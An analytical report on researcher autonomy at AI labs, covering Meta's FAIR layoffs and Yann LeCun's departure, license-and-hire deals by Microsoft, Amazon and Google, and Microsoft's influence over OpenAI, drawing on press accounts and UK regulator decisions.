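There is therefore fairly good evidence that Meta tightened its publication rules, but poor evidence of how much this hurt researchers. Reporters described a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind and the kind of paper it covered, so an outsider could look for its effects. The accounts of Meta's rule are less specific.

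### The October job cuts

On October 22, 2025, Meta told roughly 600 people in Meta Superintelligence Labs that it was cutting their jobs. Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that Meta confirmed the cuts, which affected FAIR, AI product teams and AI infrastructure. No one in TBD Lab lost their job. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that this group included many of the highly paid recent recruits.

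Wang explained the cuts in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025). With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have "more scope and impact". He may have been right about some teams. Every additional manager or committee can say no to a project, so researchers who kept their jobs might have needed fewer approvals afterward.

FAIR was badly placed to benefit, however. Some of its senior directors were laid off, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Directors in a research lab do much of the work of defending projects and arguing for chips. Junior researchers who lose their directors have to make that case themselves, to executives who want ideas for TBD Lab. The total of 600 job cuts covers three groups, not just FAIR.

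The cuts are stronger evidence of Meta's priorities than the publication review, because the company confirmed them, the memo carried Wang's name, and Meta was explicit about whom it spared. They are weaker evidence that Wang personally chose to shrink fundamental research, since Zuckerberg could have set the target and left him to carry it out.

### What LeCun said about leaving

On November 11, the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave. He was already in early talks to raise money for a start-up, according to Smith (2025) in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*. LeCun confirmed the plan eight days later on Facebook and LinkedIn. He wrote warmly about Meta in the announcement, which Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years* and Storyboard18 quoted. He was much sharper in a January 2026 interview with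 the Financial Times, which Landymore and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* both quoted at length.

| Subject | Announcement, November 2025 | Interview, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | To continue his AMI research in a company of his own | Staying had become "politically difficult" |
| Research direction | The next revolution would be systems that understand the physical world | Language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence |
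| Meta's leaders | Thanks to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and Cox | Wang is "young" and "inexperienced", though he learns fast |
| FAIR's work | Its impact was "spectacular" | Product teams passed over its new ideas for safe ones |

LeCun gave a third version in December, between the other two. He said that Zuckerberg really liked the AMI project, but they had both come to see that its applications reached far beyond Meta's core interests, so it made sense to create an independent organization with Meta as a partner and not an investor (Kantouar, 2025, *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI*).

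LeCun had practical reasons for his tone each time. In November he was still employed by Meta and wanted it as a partner. By January he was promoting a company based on the premise that language models will not be enough, so calling them a dead end also served his business. The interview is still the better source on what bothered him, because he had little to gain by offending a partner.

News reports tended to combine two of LeCun's complaints. His scientific complaint was that Meta had committed itself to the wrong technology, and he described its new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning devoted to large language models. He also suspected that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", wanted him to stop saying so in public. In the remarks that The Decoder and Landymore quoted, however, he gave no example of anyone asking him to keep quiet.

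LeCun also criticized Wang's background, saying that Wang did not know how people practice research or what would attract or repel a researcher. He was judging Wang's fitness for the job, not describing orders he had received. When the interviewer suggested that younger colleagues had not told him what to do until Wang came along, LeCun replied, "Alex isn’t telling me what to do either." He added, in a line that became a headline, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

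Press coverage could easily have given readers the opposite impression. The Decoder printed the headline quotation without the sentence about Wang and introduced it as LeCun's view of the new reporting structure, so it reads like a protest against taking orders. Landymore included the sentence but still wrote that Wang "ended up bossing LeCun around".

LeCun's denial that Wang was directing him deserves considerable weight. He knew whether it was true, and he criticized Wang too freely elsewhere in the interview to have been protecting him. Pride may have played a part, since few scientists of his standing would want to admit taking instructions from a 28-year-old with no research experience. But the denial applies only to LeCun. "A researcher like me" refers to a Turing Award winner whom other labs and investors would gladly fund, so a FAIR scientist two years out of graduate school could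 not have said the same thing to Wang.

### Why he left

LeCun's loss of autonomy best explains the timing of his departure. In April 2025 he was defending FAIR to a reporter, and by September he was talking about quitting as its chief scientist. His opinion of language models stayed the same over those five months, but his manager and his lab's purpose changed, and its publication rules changed at about the same time. The job cuts followed in October. His remark that staying had become "politically difficult" fits this explanation if he meant office politics. He may also have meant national politics, because The Decoder had noted that he opposed Donald Trump while Zuckerberg was moving closer to the administration.

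LeCun's statement that nobody was directing his work weakens this explanation. He had clearly lost influence over Meta's choices, but that is different from losing freedom in his own research. A scientist can be entirely free to study world models (systems that learn how the physical world behaves) at a company that has no intention of using them.

Scientific disagreement is the explanation for LeCun's departure with the most consistent evidence. He doubted language models well before Wang arrived and still doubted them after he left. In April 2026 he told an audience that "AI sucks" and that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A belief he had held for years cannot explain by itself why he left in 2025. But the disagreement put him at a greater disadvantage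 that year, when Meta hired a whole division of people who held the opposite view and gave them the largest share of its attention. He had also said that world models might take about a decade to mature, far longer than the timelines of months that Meta's executives had in mind.

The chance to fund his own lab made it practical for LeCun to act on all this. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, was seeking a valuation of $3 billion, according to Landymore. He wanted money for a research program, which investors were now willing to provide, and did not leave to run a business. He became executive chairman and left the chief executive's job to Alex LeBrun, describing himself as "too disorganized" and too old for it. Still, someone with his reputation could probably have raised money for a start-up years earlier, so opportunity alone does not explain why he left when he did, after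 twelve years.

FAIR's openness made it easier for LeCun to leave. His new company builds on V-JEPA, which he created at Meta and which Meta had made at least partly public. He would have found it harder to continue that work elsewhere if Meta had kept it secret. His exit also illustrates the worry behind the publication review, which is that a company's published research can help new competitors, including those started by its own scientists.

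LeCun most likely had long disagreed with Meta's direction, tolerated it while FAIR had its own purpose, and left when that purpose narrowed and outside money was available. Wang's appointment was part of that narrowing. But Zuckerberg had turned the company toward generative AI products two years before he hired Wang, and LeCun might well have left under a different chief who pursued the same plan. His departure is therefore weak evidence that a new leader took away his freedom to do research. It more strongly suggests that Meta no longer gave much weight to his views on what it should build.

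### FAIR after LeCun

Meta kept Fergus, a scientist from FAIR's founding years, in charge of the lab through Wang's arrival, the October cuts and LeCun's exit. He was still its head in June 2026, and the lab was still receiving senior scientists. When Meta hired the team of the start-up Virtue AI that month, co-founder Sanmi Koyejo was to report to Fergus, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

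The effect of the publication review would be hard to measure from FAIR's output since it began. Within about three months, the lab got the new approval step, lost staff and directors to layoffs, and learned that its best-known scientist was leaving, and any of these could reduce the number of papers. Better evidence would be the time between finishing a manuscript and releasing it, and a list of subjects on which FAIR used to publish and no longer does.

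In June 2026 Meta gave Pineau's old title, vice president of AI research, to someone from outside the lab, Dawn Song, another co-founder of Virtue AI, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). Pineau ran FAIR when she held that title. Song was to report to Nat Friedman, whose group turns research into products, and she described the next frontier as "economically valuable" AI agents.

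## Deals that license a start-up's technology and hire its leaders

Meta bought nearly half of Scale when it hired Wang. In 2024, three other technology companies had hired well-known AI leaders and licensed their start-ups' technology without buying the start-ups. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman from Inflection in March, Amazon hired David Luan from Adept in June, and Google rehired Noam Shazeer from Character.AI in August. By late 2026, only Suleyman was still at the company that had hired him, and he was no longer in charge of the products he had been hired to run.

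### How the Inflection deal worked

Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. It trained its own language models and offered a chatbot called Pi. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated its deal with Microsoft, so the structure is unusually well documented. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out five parts:

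1. Microsoft made individual job offers to Inflection's staff, and the vast majority moved.
2. Microsoft paid for a license to Inflection's intellectual property. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still sell the same technology to others.
3. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on spending it.
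5. Microsoft agreed that some of the engineers it had hired would help Inflection for a transition period.

The CMA blacked out the sums, but Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in The Information that Microsoft would pay about $650 million and hire most of a staff of 70. The South China Morning Post reported that the license was worth $620 million and the waiver of legal claims around $30 million. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, including the new employees' pay.

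Inflection used Microsoft's $650 million license fee to pay its investors, much as a purchase price would pay them in an acquisition, according to Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* puts the returns at 1.5 times the money invested in an early round of $225 million and 1.1 times that in a later round of $1.3 billion. Those returns total about $1.77 billion, so Microsoft's payment could cover little more than a third of them. Inflection was to add its own cash, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, and its investors also kept their shares.

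Investors who had backed a team and then lost it would otherwise have had good reason to fight the deal. Hoffman had an interest on both sides because he sat on Microsoft's board (Fortune, 2024).

Inflection continued as a much smaller company under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned from consumers to business customers. It sought a partial refund from CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied its chips. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power. Microsoft gained access to computing clusters through the deal, although the CMA redacted the details from its published text. Most of Inflection's researchers moved to a company with far more money for chips, while those who stayed had fewer colleagues and less reason to expect that they would train large models again.

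Adept, which made AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer), shrank in a similar way. It had never had a commercial success. About 20 employees remained, roughly a third of the staff. Semafor reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had invested.

### Why the UK regulator treated hiring as a merger

Companies usually have to report a merger in advance when they buy shares or assets above a certain size. In a license-and-hire deal the start-up keeps its owners, and Semafor noted that regulators might see this as a way around the notification rules. Regulators can still review these deals, but they tend to do so late. The CMA's own staff spotted the Inflection deal, and the formal investigation began on July 16, 2024, almost four months after the announcement (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).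 When the CMA made its decision on September 4, Suleyman had been running his division for more than five months. Even if the CMA had objected, it could hardly have ordered people to go back to their old employer.

Under UK law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, whichever legal entity carries them on. Hiring workers or buying equipment on the open market does not count as acquiring an enterprise, because those are "bare assets". So the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have got by acquiring the same people and assets separately, and whether the difference came from the way they had worked together at Inflection.

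Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Employees had resigned individually, no job offer depended on whether anyone else accepted, and some employees had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It said it needed the license only so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and its former employees now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

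The CMA answered that AI technology goes out of date quickly without the people who develop it, so the team is the core of the business. Microsoft had gained a group with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which it could not have put together by advertising vacancies. The CMA considered the transfer of this team sufficient on its own and the license further support. The support agreement also weakens Microsoft's case, since a company that had lost only some workers would not need to borrow them back to keep operating.

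The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had very few users and neither Microsoft nor its rivals regarded it as a serious competitor. For this investigation, the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business. That took Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of UK chatbot visits above the 25% needed for jurisdiction, though Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. In March 2025 the CMA closed its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) after finding that the much larger partnership did not qualify as a merger.

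The CMA's reasoning about competition also bears on researcher autonomy. If most of the value lies in how a team works together, a buyer loses part of what it paid for when it breaks up the team or imposes new methods on it. The newcomers therefore have some bargaining power over their projects and methods. The buyer's existing researchers lack this protection and may have to report to one of the newcomers.

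The US FTC also looked into these deals. A Reuters article published in The Star, *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024), reported that the agency had asked Amazon about Adept and was already investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid disclosing a merger. The FTC questioned Amazon after Adept's people had started work there. The inquiries do not show that either company broke the rules.

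### Three different jobs

| | Suleyman, Microsoft | Luan, Amazon | Shazeer, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported sum | About $650 million | About $25 million to Adept, with investors roughly recovering $414 million | $2.7 billion |
| Job | Chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI | Vice president, later head of a new AGI Lab | Vice president of engineering and co-lead of Gemini |
| Manager | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Rohit Prasad, who reported to chief executive Andy Jassy | Worked in Google DeepMind; direct manager not confirmed |
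| Teams | Copilot, Bing, Edge and the GenAI team | A small lab, set up six months after Luan arrived | An existing project, shared with other leaders |
| Existing leaders | Mikhail Parakhin and Misha Bilenko got a new manager; Parakhin left | Prasad stayed in charge | Others continued to share the lead |
| Time in the company | Since March 2024 | June 2024 to February 2026 | August 2024 to June 2026 |

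The sums are not directly comparable, because the figure for Inflection leaves out salaries and the one for Adept separates what the company received from what its investors recovered. Even so, the price of a deal does not reliably indicate how much power the hired leader gets. Google paid about four times as much as Microsoft, but Shazeer co-led one project while Suleyman took over a whole division.

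### Suleyman's authority at Microsoft

Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind before Inflection. *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024) announced that he would join Microsoft's senior leadership team and that two existing groups would report to him. These were Parakhin's entire team, which ran the consumer version of Copilot, the search engine Bing and the browser Edge, and Bilenko's GenAI team. Simonyan became Microsoft AI's chief scientist and reported to Suleyman.

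Parakhin's departure is the clearest sign that the appointment weakened an existing leader's position. He was running major products, the company put Suleyman over him, and he left. This sequence makes a connection likely, but it doesn't show whether he objected to Suleyman, to losing rank or to something else.

Nadella left some important decisions to other executives rather than Suleyman. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for Microsoft's overall AI strategy, including system architecture and partnerships. Rajesh Jha, another executive, continued to build the version of Copilot for office software. Nadella also wrote that Microsoft would keep building on the models of OpenAI, in which it was a major investor. Suleyman could therefore direct consumer products and their research, but Microsoft relied on OpenAI's researchers for its most capable models.

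This changed after Microsoft renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI in 2025. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported in November that Suleyman would lead a new superintelligence team, and that Simonyan and other core researchers would shift their focus to it. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence", which suggests that the earlier agreement had limited what its researchers could work on. He would not say how many chips the team had.

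In March 2026 Suleyman lost control of Copilot. Nadella and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had worked under Suleyman, would run the consumer and business versions together and report to Nadella. Andreou would keep a "dotted line" to Suleyman, a secondary reporting relationship with less authority. Suleyman would concentrate on models and still report to Nadella. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the change made the superintelligence team his main responsibility.

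The change clearly reduced the number of people and products under Suleyman. Constantin (2026) reports in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that Andreou was in charge of 11,000 people by June 2026. Both executives said they had long planned the change together, though executives normally say this about a reorganization whether or not it is true. The change also brought Suleyman closer to frontier research than he had been in 2024. He told staff that the company had settled its long-term plan for computing power, and that this gave him what he needed to build leading models.

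Nadella still set the goals for the models, which were to meet the needs of business customers, reduce the cost of running Microsoft's products, and advance research. Suleyman had gained resources and a larger technical task, but he was working toward goals that suited the rest of the company.

By August there was another manager between Suleyman and the researchers. GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) profiled Ali Farhadi as head of the superintelligence team inside Microsoft AI. He had joined five months earlier and had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. He said the team was keeping much of its long list of ideas on hold to concentrate on its main mission. This is normal for a large project, but it meant that not everyone on the team could pursue the problems that interested them most.

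Farhadi's views on openness show that a research leader's preferences may have little effect on company policy. He called himself "a big advocate of open source", but Microsoft had not released its frontier models openly and he had no near-term plan to do so. He also said that the industry had changed since his time at the institute, so he may have agreed with the policy.

*Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft was moving three more executives in another reorganization, placing them under Andreou and Charles Lamanna, who ran the Copilot platform, rather than Suleyman. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) covered his warnings about AI that improves AI. His title and manager were unchanged after 32 months, but his job was very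 different.

### Luan's lab at Amazon

Luan started lower in the hierarchy. He had led research and engineering at OpenAI and a language model effort at Google before he founded Adept, but Prasad was already in charge of Amazon's most ambitious AI work. Prasad, the former head of the voice assistant Alexa, had brought researchers from several parts of Amazon together to train models. According to the Reuters report *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (The Star, 2024), Luan and some of his colleagues would report to Prasad, while others from Adept joined a team that developed devices and services. GeekWire reported that Amazon also took a non-exclusive license to Adept's technology.

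In December 2024 Amazon set up the AGI Lab in San Francisco, led by Luan, with several dozen staff. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In March 2025 the lab introduced Nova Act, a model and set of tools for building agents that use web browsers. Luan had already committed to agents at Adept, so Amazon let him continue his own research agenda. Because the lab was small and separate, he also did not have to take over a large group with its own plans.

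Fortune (2025) reported the departure of Prasad, Luan's manager, in December 2025 and noted that Amazon's AI efforts had a reputation for falling behind competitors. Peter DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran who also oversaw its chips and quantum computing, took over the organization. In February 2026, Luan announced that he was leaving too, after about 20 months at the company.

Luan said he left Amazon because he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities, though GeekWire quoted him as saying there were "opportunities for me to take on more areas" at the company. If that is accurate, Amazon offered him more authority and he preferred more time for research. But he was already planning something new, and departure posts are seldom candid about conflicts, so the loss of his sponsor may also have influenced his decision.

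Prasad's departure is also a weaker explanation for Luan's exit because three of the five Adept co-founders who went to Amazon had left before Prasad did. Erich Elsen left after four months, and Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye left after about a year to become research scientists at Meta. After Luan left, only Kelsey Szot remained. Another Adept recruit, Bryan Silverthorn, was still leading research on training agent models in February, so the work continued after most of the founders left.

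Amazon closed the AGI Lab around the middle of 2026, as part of layoffs, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*. The Next Web concluded that Amazon had given up trying to build the most capable models, but Amazon said that large models were still among its most important projects and that it was concentrating on what mattered most to customers. Either way, the separate lab gave its researchers less protection than its founding might have suggested, because Amazon could close it within 18 months of creating it without the agreement of any outside shareholder or partner.

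Amazon's investment in Anthropic may have made it easier for Amazon to close its own lab, since FTC staff found that one cloud company was reluctant to pay twice for generative AI. But Amazon didn't mention Anthropic in anything it said about the closure, and the lab's loss of both its leaders within three months explains the decision at least as well.

### Shazeer's return to Google

Noam Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, while working at Google, so the company already knew his work when it rehired him. He left in 2021 and returned in August 2024, according to exchange4media's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) puts the price of the deal at $2.7 billion. Several other researchers came back to Google DeepMind with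 him, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026).

His job as co-lead gave him influence over Gemini, Google's main family of models. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* reports that people widely credited him with helping it catch up with ChatGPT. Many people worked on Gemini, so it is hard to say how much he improved it. But he was working on Google's most important model, whereas LeCun was pursuing an approach that Meta's leaders had largely set aside.

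Even so, Shazeer announced in June 2026, 22 months after his return, that he was leaving for OpenAI. He called the decision difficult, said he was proud of the team, and did not complain about his freedom. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the same month, which could have made its shares attractive to a new recruit. He left two months before Google reorganized DeepMind in August, so the new structure itself did not cause his departure, although people inside the company might already have known about the plans.

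Shazeer left a lab that valued his approach, gave him a central role and had paid billions of dollars to get him back. There is very little evidence that he had lost autonomy there, so a famous researcher's exit, including LeCun's, does not by itself show that he lost autonomy.

### Familiar researchers and outside executives

Shazeer's return looked the least risky of the three for the people already at the lab, because many of them knew his work and he was familiar with how Google trained models. Suleyman took charge of teams with established leaders and products, and one team's leader soon left. Amazon gave Luan a new lab, which avoided most of that problem but left him with little authority over the rest of the company's AI research.

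By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, though, even if researchers trusted Shazeer's decisions more than an outside executive's, they might get their own way less often under him because he could judge more of their proposals himself.

How long each man stayed does not show which arrangement worked better. Suleyman has stayed longest, but his Microsoft stock vests over ten years, according to Fast Company Middle East, so he has a financial reason to stay regardless of his autonomy. Researchers whose skills every rival wants may also leave sooner than executives, however much autonomy they have. Luan and Shazeer could both have achieved much of what they came for within two years.

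Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of the deal from that of the job. Microsoft created a division, Amazon a small lab and Google a shared technical role, and each company was changing its AI strategy at the same time. All three deals involved leaders famous enough to attract reporters, so they may differ from cheaper deals that put a lesser-known founder in charge of a team. The cases do show that a license-and-hire deal does not always put a newcomer over existing teams, since Luan got a new lab, and that it does not always end within two years.

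Evidence is missing about the people who had no part in the negotiations. Bilenko's GenAI team would be a particularly good test, because its members kept the same employer in March 2024 when Nadella changed the executive above their manager. Comparing their projects, chip budgets and papers from the year before and the year after would show more about research autonomy than studying the careers of the three men the companies paid so much to hire.

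## OpenAI's investors, new executives and research staff

Four months before Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, it offered a job to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its offer helped employees force the board to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Some OpenAI researchers have since had trouble getting computing power from the company's leaders.

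### What Microsoft's money bought

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft invested in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The fullest public account of the terms is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), although the regulator redacted much of it at the companies' request.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Rights over the nonprofit's board | Terms for computing power |
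|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Could appoint a director, but never did | Microsoft becomes the exclusive cloud provider |
| March 2021 | About $2 billion | The same unused right | Exclusive |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | None | Exclusive; OpenAI must buy capacity on supercomputers that Microsoft builds |
| December 2023 | None | A nonvoting observer, until July 2024 | Exclusive |
| October 2024 | Redacted | None | Exclusive |
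| January 2025 | None | None | First refusal on most new capacity; OpenAI may add its own, mainly for research and training |

The 2021 figure is an inference, because the CMA redacted the amount but gave $13 billion as the total for the first three investments. The Independent's *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI* puts the total by March 2025 at more than $14 billion.

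Microsoft's formal power over the board shrank as its investment grew. The 2023 agreement, which came with by far its largest investment, dropped Microsoft's right to appoint a director. Its remaining votes mostly covered protections any large investor would expect. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

The commercial terms were much stronger. Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's computing power and had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included AGI. OpenAI could still use and sell the technology, but it had to host its models on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could also still decide which models to develop and what research to pursue, and its leaders determined how much say its researchers had in those decisions.

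### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who did not work there, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft learned of this less than an hour before the public did. The board's formal authority decided the outcome that day, and Microsoft's $13 billion investment did not give it the right to be consulted.

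Staff began to respond within hours. Brockman and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, resigned, according to Victor and Efrati in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*. Altman and the executive team negotiated directly with the board over the following days, while Microsoft had very little contact with it.

Late on Sunday, November 19, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead its own new AI research lab. Its influence then came from what it could offer outside OpenAI. Few other companies could have given the team enough chips to continue its work, and Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology. It would pay Inflection for a similar license the following March.

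On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's employees signed a public letter to the board, threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down themselves. Sutskever signed too and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The staff now had the most influence, because OpenAI would have had almost no one left to run its models if the board had kept its decision.

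Early on Tuesday, November 21, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join its new lab. That made the employees' threat to resign more believable, since they knew they would have jobs to go to. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley were to leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it. The changes took effect on November 29.

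After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA described Microsoft as having influenced these events but not driven them. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but stressed that OpenAI's staff and executives had organized the petition themselves. Altman shared the proposed list of new directors with Microsoft, but its view was not decisive.

Far fewer employees might have signed the letter threatening to leave if Microsoft had not offered them jobs. If they hadn't signed, Microsoft would have hired one executive and perhaps a few of his colleagues. An investor with no vote can therefore affect who leads a lab if it can employ the people the lab depends on. This gives it less influence over ordinary decisions, because employees won't threaten to leave together over one team's budget.

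### The promise of 20%

Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In 2024, employees told Fortune that the team had not received that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk, because the promise was based on what OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that year and 300 in 2025, a team that received 20 units every year would have about 7% of the total in 2025. If the promise meant 5 units a year, as some staff thought it might, the share would be less than 2%.

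Microsoft supplied the chips, but it probably did not cause the shortfall. In submissions dated December 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide resources among research and training, safety work and products. OpenAI had a reason to stress its independence to a merger regulator, but nothing in the published decision contradicts this claim. Microsoft's exclusivity may still have worsened the competition for chips by limiting how many OpenAI could get elsewhere.

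Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", that its research was getting harder to do, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Months later, ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* repeated Leike's line about "shiny products".

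Leike's account is unusually useful evidence about autonomy because he named the resource he lacked, and other people independently told Fortune the same thing. His broader complaint about priorities is harder to assess because a head of safety research, like most other team leaders, will nearly always want more of the company's attention.

Sutskever made no such complaint. He had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and then lost his own board seat, but he praised OpenAI's leadership when he left the company. He soon started his own AI company. The dispute over Altman may have influenced his departure more than access to chips did.

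OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month and moved its remaining members to other research groups. By August, nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Kokotajlo had become a critic of OpenAI, and his figure does not separate people who left because they lacked resources from those who left for other reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, also left for Anthropic in August, according to Obsolete.

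The departures soon reached the top of the research organization. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, left in September, less than a year after the staff had won Altman's return. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman called the changeover amicable and said the executives had not coordinated their exits.

### The UK regulator's finding and the 2025 recapitalization

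The CMA opened its inquiry because of the November crisis, to determine whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. UK law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and a high degree of it, but did not have control.

During the inquiry, OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. But in September 2024, while the two companies were negotiating over computing power and OpenAI's future structure, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted. Each statement suited OpenAI at the time, so the internal documents are better evidence than either.

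Those documents mostly concern business. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead. OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT features on Apple devices went ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. The CMA also found that Microsoft could use its supply of chips to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The published text contains no example of Microsoft choosing or stopping a research project, though the redacted passages could contain one.

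Microsoft's January 2025 terms with OpenAI helped OpenAI's researchers more than anyone else at the company. Microsoft let OpenAI build extra computing capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training, which made the Stargate data center project with SoftBank and Oracle possible. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Research teams could get more chips from outside Microsoft, but OpenAI's executives still decided which teams received them.

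On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced its investors' capped claims with ordinary shares. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to the companies' announcements that day, Microsoft held about 27% and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

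The Foundation appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time, while Microsoft appoints none despite owning slightly more shares than the Foundation. The board therefore still has the formal authority it used to fire Altman in 2023, but it also still depends on employees who could leave.

Microsoft gained a stake worth about $135 billion. Its license to OpenAI's models and products was extended to 2032 and now covered models built after AGI. An independent panel now had to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring on its own that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which allowed Suleyman's team to train frontier models.

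In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft had used its position as supplier to pressure OpenAI, so this was a larger concession than a board seat would have been. The two companies revised the partnership again in 2026, and some of the October terms may no longer apply.

### An outside chief for products

In May 2025, Altman announced that Fidji Simo would run a new division called Applications, which combined OpenAI's existing product, business and operations teams. Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had been an executive at Facebook. She started in August and reported to Altman, who kept direct oversight of research, computing power and safety systems. He said that her arrival would let him spend more time on those areas.

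Simo's appointment formally changed little for OpenAI's researchers. Wang, also an outsider, had been put in charge of Meta's research staff, but Simo was to work alongside OpenAI's. Product and research teams still needed the same chips, however, and Altman settled disputes between them.

Simo had more influence than her original role suggested, and OpenAI later renamed the job chief executive of AGI deployment. In *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 credited her with an important part in the decision to scale back side projects. OpenAI downgraded or closed work on video generation, hardware and AI for science, and the heads of its Sora video team and its science group left.

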